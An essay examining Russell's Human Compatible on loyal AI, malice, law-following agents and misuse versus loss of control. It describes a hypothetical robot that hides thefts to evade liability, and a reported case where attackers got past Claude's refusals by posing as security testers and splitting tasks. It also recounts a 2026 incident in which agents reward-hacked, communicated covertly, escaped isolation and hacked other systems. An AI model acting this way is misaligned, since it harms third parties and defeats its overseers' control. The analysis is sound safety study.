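The EU proposal treats addictive designs more mildly than deceptive ones. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, users could turn off features such as endless scrolling, but companies could leave them on by default. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch member of the European Parliament who initiated the ban on undressing apps, called this a "historic mistake". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also argues that the proposal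 leaves too much to users. The people who most need to turn off an addictive feature are probably the least likely to do it. One advantage of an off switch is that officials don't have to decide how much scrolling is too much.

The European Commission may not need the new law to act against the largest platforms. Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act.

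### The ban on social scoring

The AI Act also bans some of the point systems that Russell criticises in chapter 4. The ban covers AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. It applies to companies as well as governments. If an EU city used AI to run a scheme like Meritown's, it could hardly justify having police monitor residents because they had lost points for petitioning officials. A city that only gave rewards would be more likely to stay within the law, but Russell's objections about kindness and Goodhart's law would apply equally.

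None of these bans cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the AI Act does not apply to them. An intelligence service that used AI to manipulate a government's opponents in ways that are illegal for a company could therefore claim to be exempt. Human rights law, including the freedom to hold opinions without interference that Russell left out of his quotation, would still bind the government.

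## What would an assistance-game machine do for a malicious owner?

Laws on manipulation and social scoring mostly restrain organisations that use AI on the public, and do less about a private machine that faithfully serves a cruel owner. An assistance-game machine is designed to satisfy preferences it has to learn, so its effect on other people depends on whose preferences count. The simplest answer is to count only the owner's. Russell calls this loyal AI, and in chapter 9 he explains why he rejects it (pp. 215–217).

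### The delayed plane

In Russell's story, Robbie the robot reminds Harriet that she is having dinner with her husband that evening for their twentieth anniversary. She has forgotten, and is due to meet the secretary-general at half past seven. Robbie had warned her about the clash, but she overrode him, and now she can't tell the secretary-general that she is too busy. Robbie has already delayed the secretary-general's plane with "some kind of computer malfunction". The secretary-general apologises and offers to meet Harriet for lunch the next day.

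If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will never do this, because she wouldn't want it. If she is indifferent to them, he has no reason to hold back, since a loyal machine has no ethics except its owner's. Russell asks why Robbie would not also steal from online bank accounts for her. The off switch, which worked well in the hotel example, doesn't protect other people here, because Harriet has no objection to Robbie's plans and so no reason to use it.

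Harm from AI is usually described as either deliberate misuse or loss of control. Delaying the plane was neither, because Harriet did not ask Robbie to interfere with it and he did what she would have wanted.

### Why liability teaches Robbie to hide

Russell first considers strict liability, which would make Harriet or Robbie's manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie does, even if they were not careless. In most American states, a dog's owner is strictly liable if it bites a small child in a park. Under strict liability, Robbie would try to avoid anything that could get Harriet into trouble. Russell objects that Robbie would still delay planes and steal money, but would make sure nobody could detect it.

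The comparison with dogs fails because a dog doesn't hide its bites. Suppose Robbie can steal $10,000 for Harriet, with a one-in-ten chance that somebody traces the theft and she has to pay $50,000. The expected penalty is $5,000, so the theft is profitable. If a court raises the penalty to $200,000, the expected penalty becomes $20,000 and the theft is no longer profitable, but Robbie now has a reason to hide it better. If he can cut the chance of detection to one in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to $2,000 and the theft is profitable again.

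Russell may be too quick to dismiss liability when the manufacturer has to pay. The manufacturer gets none of the stolen money, and it sells many robots. If a million of them each steal once and one theft in a hundred is discovered, the manufacturer owes $2 billion, which is a good reason to build robots that don't steal. Liability also works better for harm that is hard to hide, such as knocking somebody over.

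Russell treats the failure of strict liability as an example of the loophole principle, which he introduces in chapter 8 (pp. 202–203). According to this principle, if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so, or from doing something effectively equivalent. The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested protecting the off switch by telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who came near. His evidence for the principle is tax law, which people have been trying to write without loopholes for thousands of years. He says the best way to prevent tax avoidance is to have taxpayers who want to pay.

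Even if the law could prevent every crime, a loyal Robbie with an indifferent owner would be unpleasant to live near. He would push in at the supermarket checkout whenever he could, and he would walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell expects societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes such machines found (p. 216). People mostly don't exploit loopholes, either because they aren't clever enough to find them or because they understand the moral principles behind the rules.

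A sadistic Harriet is worse, because she prefers other people to suffer. Robbie would look for ways to hurt them, either legally or undetected. Robbie would then have to report back to her, since she can't enjoy cruelty that she doesn't know about. Russell concludes that loyal AI is hard to make work unless the machine also considers other people's preferences (p. 217).

### Counting everyone and ignoring malice

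The obvious correction is to give everyone's preferences equal weight and have the machine maximise the total (p. 219). Russell cites in support the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the only test of what is good for people is what they themselves want. Harsanyi made one exception, for the wish to harm others, and a machine would need the same exception for reasons of simple arithmetic.

Russell divides a person's preferences into two parts, their own well-being and their concern for other people's (pp. 228–229). An endnote (p. 319) gives the formula:

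Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + *C* × Bob's well-being

Russell calls *C* the caring factor. If it is positive, Alice is nice to some degree, and if it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from Bob's losses even when her own life is no better, which Russell calls negative altruism.

Suppose that Alice's caring factor is −1.5, so her utility rises by 1.5 for each unit of well-being that Bob loses. She wants Robbie to do something that lowers Bob's well-being by 4 and leaves her own unchanged. Her utility would rise by 1.5 × 4 = 6. A machine loyal to Alice counts only this +6 and goes ahead. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences gets 6 − 4 = +2 and also goes ahead. A machine that ignores malice sets Alice's gain to zero, gets −4 and refuses.

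The table adds two more invented cases. A positive number means that the machine goes ahead.

| Case | Loyal to Alice | Plain sum | Sum that ignores malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice enjoys Bob's loss of 4 | +6 | +2 | −4 |
| Alice and 99 others each gain 0.05 for every unit that Bob loses | +0.2 | +16 | −4 |
| Alice takes something worth 6 to her and 4 to Bob | +6 | +2 | +2 |

In the second case nobody hates Bob very much. His loss of 4 gives each of the hundred people only 0.2, but together they gain 20, which outweighs it. In general, if *n* people each gain *k* for every unit that Bob loses, hurting him raises the plain sum whenever *n* × *k* is more than 1. With *k* at 0.05, 21 people are enough. The size of the loss makes no difference, because their pleasure grows in proportion to it.

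Ten friends who each lost 0.5 for every unit that Bob lost could save him, because their losses would subtract 20 from the total in the second case and bring it down to −4. Under the plain sum, popular people are therefore safer than those whom many others dislike, such as members of an unpopular minority.

Harsanyi would ignore malice because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. Russell agrees, and says that designers may put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" (p. 229). This can be reconciled with his statement nine pages earlier that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences should be, because the machine can accept that hurting Bob would please Alice and still refuse to help her hurt him.

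The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, replying to Harsanyi, argued that social evaluation should ignore both altruism and malice where they make people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. This would stop Robbie from acting on a mere wish that Bob should suffer. But it seems that a sadist's pleasure would still count, because it is part of her welfare. Harsanyi's exclusion, as Russell uses it, covers that pleasure too.

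### Greed and disapproval

The third case in the table involves no malice. Alice wants something that belongs to Bob and values it more than he does, so ignoring malice changes nothing. Most bad actors are probably more like her than like the sadistic Harriet. A blackmailer, for example, wants the money and may not care whether the victim suffers.

Russell answers a similar objection, that a machine maximising the total would kill one person and use the organs to save five. He says such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian would not consider it (p. 219). The same applies to theft. If a thousand people each lose 0.01 because they live among robots that steal, the total in the third case falls from +2 to −8. But a secret theft frightens nobody, so this answer could again lead to a Robbie who hides what he does.

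Russell defines preferences broadly enough to include things the person never finds out about, so if people don't want robots to steal from them in secret, an undiscovered theft still goes against their preferences. The machine then has to judge how much a thousand strangers care about this, which is harder than adding up numbers in a table. An impartial machine would also have no special reason to give Alice the proceeds, so it would be little help to a thief.

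Well-meaning disapproval raises a different difficulty. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams discuss it in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection that reprints Harsanyi's essay. They imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They argue that the stronger wish need not matter more morally. Mr A may bear Ms B no malice, since he may think the book would corrupt her.

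If reading the book is worth 3 to Ms B and costs each of a hundred neighbours 0.05, the total is 3 − 5 = −2. A machine that ignores only malicious preferences would therefore keep the book from her. The official in chapter 4 who wants to train citizens to be good could defend much of his scheme this way. To prevent this, the machine would have to give less weight to people's wishes about how others live, or respect rights regardless of the total. Sen and Williams point out that protecting such rights can rule out changes that everyone involved would prefer. Russell says in an endnote (p. 319) that his approach can accommodate people who hold different moral theories, which leaves room for some of this.

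### Telling malice from rivalry

A machine has to recognise malice before it can ignore it. Russell thinks that negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and from pride, by which he means pleasure in being better off than others (pp. 229–230). The development economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs said that the farmer must be terribly sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

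Russell's endnote adds envy (*E*) and pride (*P*) to the formula, both of which depend on the difference between Alice's well-being and Bob's. After rearranging,

Alice's utility = (1 + *E* + *P*) × Alice's well-being + (*C* − *E* − *P*) × Bob's well-being.

Enough envy or pride makes the weight on Bob's well-being negative, just as sadism does. An ambitious runner who does not care about Bob's well-being either way (*C* = 0) and has a pride of 0.5 has a utility of 1.5 times her own well-being minus 0.5 times his. She will make the same choices as a mild sadist with a caring factor of −⅓.

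Kindness can also hide envy. Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and her envy and pride add up to 0.4. Her utility is 1.4 times her own well-being plus 0.1 times Bob's. Another Alice has no envy or pride and a caring factor of about 0.07. Both will give up the same amount to help Bob, so Robbie can't tell them apart from such choices. If he gives no weight to envy and pride, he should treat the first Alice as caring about Bob seven times as much as the second does. Russell describes this problem without numbers (p. 231) and warns that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem.

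If Robbie ignored them completely, he would be a strange coach, because he would see no point in helping the runner finish first instead of second if her time was the same. Russell notes that people spend vast sums on what economists call positional goods, such as medals and luxury cars, whose value depends partly on other people not having them. A machine that didn't understand this would misunderstand much of ordinary life.

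One useful test of spite is whether somebody would accept a loss to hurt another person. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments that look for this, including "money burning games" and "vendetta games". A baker who cuts her prices to win a rival's customers gains something even if she feels no ill will, but if she pays to have the rival's oven broken when she has nothing to gain from it, she is acting out of spite. Real choices are rarely so clear, since breaking a rival's oven usually brings in customers too.

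Robbie also has to interpret actions in context. In one of Russell's examples, an angry and frustrated Harriet slaps a ten-year-old child and may regret it at once (p. 234). Robbie should usually attribute the slap to a loss of self-control, not to sadism. Revenge is a harder case. Russell accepts in an endnote that revenge helps to keep members of a community in line, but says that punishment aimed at deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. A machine that ignored a victim's wish for revenge could therefore still support sending the attacker to prison.

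If Robbie mistakes rivalry for malice, he may refuse to help the runner win. If he mistakes one person's mild malice for rivalry, Bob still has some protection, because his own loss counts in full. The runner with a pride of 0.5, for example, would gain less from hurting Bob than Bob would lose. That protection can fail when the malice is very strong or comes from a crowd. A cautious designer could therefore count ordinary pride but limit the total ill will that counts against any one person, so that a crowd could not outweigh the victim's loss.

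### Lying to a machine that serves everyone

A malicious owner who knows that Robbie ignores malice has a reason to disguise it. Shortly after the book came out, Russell and some colleagues studied the simpler problem of whether people would be honest with a machine that serves several of them at once. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) defines a game in which a robot learns what each person wants by watching them, then maximises some combination of their payoffs, such as the total or the payoff of whoever does worst. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so they don't share a goal with the robot, unlike Harriet when she was making paperclips.

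Suppose a robot controls a thermostat shared by Alice, who likes 20 degrees, and Bob, who likes 24, and it splits the difference at 22. If Alice behaves as though she likes 16, the robot chooses 20, which is what she wants. Bob can respond by pretending to like 28. Fickinger and colleagues used a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how general this problem is. When what people do while the robot is learning matters little compared with what the robot does afterwards, a method that follows fixed rules can make honesty everyone's best policy only if it allows no more than two outcomes or lets one person decide.

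Another test used a common method of learning goals from behaviour in a small simulated grid with two simulated people. When their goals partly overlapped, the first person did best by behaving honestly. When their goals were entirely different, the computer found a misleading route that served the first person better than an honest one.

The researchers' remedy was to make lying uncomfortable. To convince the robot that she likes 16 degrees, Alice has to live at 16 degrees while it watches. If it watches for ten days, she puts up with 4 degrees of discomfort a day, or 40 in all. If the robot then runs the heating for two weeks, her lie spares her 2 degrees a day, or 28 in all, so she would do better to be honest. Over a hundred days it would spare her 200, so she would gain by lying. The researchers proved that a long enough learning period makes honesty the best strategy in a simple game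 where people choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed a method that avoids Gibbard's limits by having people first do some work for their own benefit while the robot learns.

This would make some malice harder to disguise. If Alice wants to ruin Bob by taking his land, and pretends that she needs it to grow vegetables, she may have to spend a summer growing vegetables. But that is little work for someone who badly wants to hurt Bob. The first paper has no rule for leaving out malicious preferences, so it deals with selfish people but not with spiteful ones. Its simple game does assume that each person's payoffs add up to the same total, so nobody can get their way by claiming to feel everything a thousand times more strongly than others do.

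### Who would buy an impartial robot?

In what Russell calls the Somalia problem, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves (p. 226). Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would do no good to anyone.

Russell suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. Society might compensate her if it wants him to help other people, and robots could coordinate so they don't all go to Somalia at once. Russell doesn't work out how much loyalty would be enough, but by a rough calculation it could be a lot.

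Suppose that dinner is worth 1 to Harriet and that Robbie's evening in Somalia would be worth 50 to the people there. He stays to cook only if he gives her preferences more than 50 times the weight of theirs. Suppose also that delaying the plane is worth 1 to Harriet and harms the secretary-general and the other passengers by a total of 30. At a weight of 51, Robbie's total is 51 − 30 = +21, so he delays the plane. The extra weight that keeps him at home, and so makes him worth buying, can therefore also lead him to harm strangers for Harriet's benefit. Coordination among robots would reduce the problem, because one more robot in Somalia is worth less if thousands are already there.

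One possible solution is to use different weights for helping and harming. Robbie could favour Harriet heavily when he decides whom to help, but treat everyone equally when his actions would make somebody worse off. Most people already behave this way. Parents feed their own children first, but they don't usually steal food from the children next door. However, the designer would then have to tell Robbie what counts as harming someone and what counts as merely failing to help them, and much of the law consists of attempts to draw that line.

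A robot that ignores its owner's malice should be much easier to sell than one that weighs everyone's interests equally. Most buyers have no wish to hurt anyone, so they would lose nothing if their robot refused to hurt people for its owner's pleasure. The malicious buyers the rule is meant to restrain would look for a different robot.

### Machines that obey the law

The legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, systems that can do a person's work on a computer, should be "loyal to their principals", the people they serve, "but only within the bounds of the law". Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even if nobody could ever trace the crime.

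O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. They agree with Russell that making the owner liable gives such a machine a reason to avoid the crimes that are easiest to detect, but no reason to respect the law itself. A henchman might also make a better criminal than a person. It would be less likely to betray its boss for a lighter sentence, its owner might be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes even from the owner, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. The sadistic Harriet would lose that deniability because she wants to hear what Robbie has done.

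The scholars would give AI agents legal duties but no rights, and require companies to design agents that take those duties seriously. Language models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability, so an agent could look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The scholars prefer this to having programmers translate statutes into code. They are unsure which laws agents should have to follow, but think the core of criminal and constitutional law matters most.

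O'Keefe and colleagues' case is strongest for governments. In one of their examples, an American prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his sight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The missed doses permanently damage his eyesight, but he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have no one to sue, because the system is not a person in law, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. A human warden might also have held back for fear of prosecution, which a machine does not face. They add that loyal machines would help an aspiring dictator, much as autonomous weapons would, by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate.

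Russell's loophole principle, which seems to imply that this approach must fail, concerns machines that have an incentive to get round a rule. His own answer to tax avoidance is a taxpayer who wants to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues similarly want agents with a strong motivation to obey the law. They disagree about whether a machine can have that motivation and still work for Harriet. If her wishes are its goal and the law only limits how it may pursue them, it will search for the most profitable plan that the law allows, and some of those plans will be loopholes. An agent that tried to follow the purpose of a law, as a good judge would, might avoid many of them, but nobody has yet shown that engineers can reliably build one.

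A perfectly law-abiding Robbie would walk past the person having a heart attack wherever the law doesn't require him to help. Russell's machine would stop, because that person's life matters far more than ice cream. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, argued that if a law is obviously a good idea in all circumstances, an AI system that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This is a fair objection if the system counts everyone's preferences, but if it counts only Harriet's, a law against theft may be all that protects her neighbours.

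The proposal has a milder form of the Somalia problem. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that every legal limit is a disadvantage to the owner, so some customers will prefer a henchman if they can buy one. They therefore want legal requirements, and in high-stakes settings such as government they would make anyone who deploys an agent show beforehand that it follows the law. The work is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss it, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law has precedents for an actor with duties but no full legal personality, and whether the idea is technically feasible.

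A law-following machine is also only as good as the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think that laws have an advantage over other standards for AI because democracies enact them, but people who live under a dictatorship don't have that advantage. In a city like Meritown, a machine that followed the local regulations would deduct points from residents for petitioning officials. Following the law could still limit what a machine does for a bad government, because such governments often break their own rules. For example, a machine that followed East Germany's constitution would have had to refuse to tap telephones for the Stasi.

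## Why does misuse remain if the design works?

A machine that weighs everyone's preferences, or refuses illegal orders, protects the public only from the people who use it. Russell reaches this problem in chapter 10, "Problem Solved?", which begins by supposing that his research programme has succeeded (p. 246), so that engineers can build provably beneficial AI and nobody need fear losing control of superintelligent machines. He then warns that "Bondian villains" may get round the safeguards and release machines against which humanity has no defence.

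A mathematical guarantee applies only to things that meet its assumptions. The off-switch result assumes a robot that is uncertain what Harriet wants and treats her behaviour as evidence of it, so the result does not cover a robot that somebody else built with a fixed objective.

The people with the strongest reason to reject the safe design are also the most dangerous. On page 253 Russell imagines Dr. Evil, who is plotting world domination from an underground bunker and would find regulation intolerable. Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would also want to avoid any limits on design, so that they could use AI to control weapons or to plan and commit crimes. If 99 per cent of developers adopted the safe design, accidents might fall by about 99 per cent, but deliberate harm would fall by much less, because most of the developers who meant harm would be among those who refused. Russell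 said in his 2020 lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* that problems of misuse and overuse were "completely unsolved".

### Many hands

Russell explains on pages 249 and 250 why AI is harder to contain than nuclear technology was. The United States dominated nuclear technology after the Second World War. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, and it started work in 1957. AI research, by contrast, happens mostly in companies and universities, outside secure national laboratories. In 2019 the leading companies were American and Chinese. Russell takes some comfort in the fact that the main players all want to keep control of their systems, whatever else they disagree about.

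His comparison makes the nuclear case look easier than it was. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the United States had lost its monopoly before Eisenhower made his proposal. Bombs have stayed out of criminals' hands more because of the materials they need than because of any monopoly. Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and take large plants to make, and inspectors can measure how much a country has.

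Training the most capable AI models also takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing. Dr. Evil may therefore not need to train his own. He could take a model that somebody else has trained and remove its safeguards, or trick it into ignoring them.

### Why would a failed plot be worse?

Russell then writes of Dr. Evil, "The danger is not so much that the evil schemes would succeed" (p. 253). He expects the schemes to fail because the people behind them will lose control of badly designed systems. He is most worried about systems that have evil objectives and access to weapons.

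Russell doesn't explain why failure would be worse than success, but the reason follows from his earlier chapters. A villain's own wishes limit the damage he does on purpose. A blackmailer needs victims who are alive and can pay, and a dictator needs people to rule. A machine built on the standard model has only the limits that somebody wrote into its objective. Suppose Dr. Evil tells his machine to make sure no government can ever oppose him. The most reliable way might be to kill everyone who could form one. Dr. Evil would also be an obstacle, since he might change his mind and try to switch the machine off.

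A rough calculation shows when Russell would be right. Suppose that a plot has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, which would kill a million people, and a 1 per cent chance of ending with the machine out of control. Success then accounts for

0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.

The plot's success accounts for 100,000 expected deaths. A 1 per cent chance of losing control accounts for more than that if losing control would kill over 10 million people. If it would kill all eight billion people on Earth, it accounts for 80 million expected deaths, 800 times as many. But if the machine is so weak that somebody can unplug it, losing control kills nobody, and the whole danger comes from the plot succeeding.

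Russell's claim is therefore about very capable machines, though he makes it in a passage that also covers ordinary criminals. The claim makes misuse a version of the control problem, which is the subject of the rest of his book. This may be why he gives misuse less than two pages. If villains mostly fail by losing control of their machines, work on preventing loss of control also deals with the worst they could do.

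### Simple systems succeed

Most of the misuse Russell describes in chapter 4 does not fail in this way, because the software is too simple to escape anyone's control. A face-matching program has no plans and no reason to resist being switched off. Chinese police who bought such programs wanted less protest and got it. Small language models can persuade people without pursuing any goal outside the conversation. The autonomous weapons in chapter 4 need little intelligence, and Russell fears them because they would work as intended.

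Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system that is working exactly as intended, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They also warn that severe harm is not the same as extinction, since people live in many places and can often recover from a disaster. Russell could use this to argue in his defence that civilisation can survive the harm done by a villain with a simple system.

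But a successful plot can do permanent harm even if it kills few people, and the calculation above leaves this out because it counts only deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other outcomes that humanity could never reverse. In one, civilisation collapses. In the other, people lose all meaningful influence over its future, though they may remain alive and prosperous. A dictator with cheap surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers could bring nearly everyone close to the second outcome, even if his machines did exactly as he told them.

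### Could a villain keep control?

A villain could keep control of even a very capable machine, because the part of Russell's design that protects the off switch would work equally well for him. In the hotel example, Robbie was unsure what the booking was worth to Harriet, and he did 8 points better by letting her stop him. The arithmetic is the same if Dr. Evil takes Harriet's place and the plan is a raid on a bank's computers, so the machine would explain the raid to him and leave the switch alone.

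A villain therefore has good reason to follow most of Russell's advice. He would build a machine that is uncertain about his preferences and defers to him, and would drop only the requirement that it take other people's preferences into account. The result would be loyal AI, which Russell has already rejected as dangerous. Better methods for controlling machines could then make evil schemes more likely to succeed.

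However, many villains will be careless. Dr. Evil can't publish his design for other researchers to criticise, and he may be in a hurry. Russell's prediction fits someone like him better than it fits a well-funded intelligence service.

In the best-documented recent case of misuse, people stayed in charge of the AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which the company says the Chinese state sponsored. In September 2025 Anthropic found that the group was using Claude Code to break into computer systems. It had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

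People chose the targets, and Claude did about 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it would be to spies. People approved each major step, such as moving from searching to attacking, and decided which data to keep.

The group spent very little time supervising Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and a person was involved for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, Claude worked for 18 to 30 minutes for every minute of human attention. This much attention was enough for the group to stay in charge.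 Anthropic describes no case in which Claude attacked an organisation that the group hadn't chosen.

The group's main technical difficulty was that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed that passwords worked when they did not, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results. The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed it and closed the accounts. A group running its own copy of a model would not face that risk.

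GTG-1002 also got round the safeguards in a way that Russell's argument doesn't consider. Dr. Evil avoids the safe design, but this group lied to Claude, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. Its members claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent separately. Claude is not an assistance-game machine, but a machine that learns what people want from their behaviour could also be deceived by people who are pretending, as the thermostat example showed.

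This is one case, and Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. But the case was not isolated. Malpedia, an online catalogue of research on malicious software, attaches 37 further labels of the same kind to a misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026. The labels don't show whether any of those groups lost control of what they were using.

### Losing control without a villain

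In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of its AI agents, although nobody involved meant any harm. The company was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, on computers it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

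The agents were trying to get a good score on a test of 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up, and some began to look for the answers on other companies' computers. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they also found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared system. Of the tasks they discussed there during the incident, 93 per cent were among the 198.

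The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* gives figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Much of the attack was pointless. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but after reading a published description of the test, they acted on the assumption that the marking software would also check how they had got it. They went on attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the software didn't include. Russell's King Midas problem usually involves a machine that achieves the wrong objective too well, whereas these agents broke into another company in pursuit of a score without raising it.

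In some of their written reasoning, the agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent paused over this, and another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The causes OpenAI lists include the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals, reward hacking, unauthorised communication and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

The incident supports Russell's claim about Dr. Evil, because OpenAI was much better placed to control its agents than a villain would be. It had a security team and monitoring software, and it had already rebuilt the shared system once, after an outage on 4 July. The agents were leaving messages there again by 8 July. They attacked Hugging Face over the following days, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers, taking full control of one of its research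 clusters between 13 and 19 July. A villain who let similar agents act freely could lose control of his own computers too.

Yet the agents did much less damage than they could have. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation said that every destructive command sent to its cloud services was only a simulation, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out. This caution may have come from the objective, since destroying Hugging Face's data would not have helped anyone pass the test. Agents whose objective was to cause damage might have had no reason to hold back. The incident shows how people can lose control of capable agents, but it isn't a test of Russell's worst case, in which the objective itself is evil.

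The outside evidence is also incomplete. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That leaves out most of the time the agents were inside OpenAI's own network, the period that matters most for whether machines act against their owners.

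OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, will soon be as capable. Villains would then have access to agents like these and would probably be less able to contain them.

### A government has nothing to circumvent

Russell lists "rogue nations" among those who would get round the rules, as though bad governments were outlaws in a system that other governments run. But a government writes the rules in its own country, so it doesn't need to evade them to watch its citizens with software. It can even require the software to meet every technical safety standard. The software could defer to its operators, ask before doing anything drastic and let them switch it off, even if those operators were the secret police.

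Russell makes the most important point himself four pages earlier, where he says that in far too many countries government is "a means for one group of people to impose its will on others" (p. 249). He says this while arguing that governments resemble badly designed machines. Elections are supposed to tell governments what people want, but he estimates that they carry about one byte of information every few years. He does not ask what governments that impose one group's will on others would do with the power to regulate AI.

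The evidence from earlier sections suggests that governments would mostly exempt themselves. Chinese police bought facial recognition openly, through public contracts. The EU's AI rules are among the world's strictest, but they don't apply to systems that governments use only for national security.

States sometimes face constraints. GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude because it was using a foreign company's product, and the company could cut off its access. A government with an equally capable model of its own would not face that constraint. Russell hopes that the leading players share an interest in control, but that would not prevent misuse either, because a repressive government wants to keep its AI under control as much as anyone does. Two governments could agree on every measure to prevent loss of control, keep the agreement and still use AI against their own citizens.

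Russell later gave states more attention. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm a whole society by who made the technology and what they intended. When a particular group made it and meant to cause harm, they also ask whether the group was acting for a government, which puts criminals and states in separate categories. They say that AI can easily harm society when states use it in war, civil war or law enforcement. Law enforcement is an important inclusion because it covers officials who are following their own country's rules.

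*Human Compatible* simplifies by using Harriet and Robbie to stand for the whole human race and all its machines. Critch and Russell argue that this isn't enough, partly because people can misuse systems that are otherwise "aligned", meaning that the systems do what their users want.

### The creature or its creator?

In "Raging robots, hapless humans", a review for *Nature* in October 2019, the ethicist David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute argued that the book centres on a tension over whether the problem is to control the creature or its creator. The worry about the creature goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people fear that machines will enslave their makers. For the worry about the creator, Leslie turned to Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 that the danger to society came from what people make of the machine and not from the machine itself. Wiener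 worried about the creature too. Ten years later he warned against putting the wrong purpose into a machine, and Russell uses that warning for the King Midas problem.

Russell's Dr. Evil example combines misuse with loss of control, since a wicked creator loses control of his AI. Russell treats the AI as the greater danger, even when its creator is as bad as possible. Scott Alexander has a similar emphasis. *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (Works in Progress, 2022) quotes him as saying that humans misusing technology is "as old as dirt", while technology misusing itself is a new problem. This is a good reason for some researchers to concentrate on the new problem, but it doesn't make the old one smaller. Secret police are also old, and AI removes the shortage of staff that limited them.

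Researchers now usually distinguish misuse from misalignment by asking whose intentions are bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to the most serious risks. It defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend. Under these definitions, GTG-1002 is misuse and the Hugging Face incident is misalignment.

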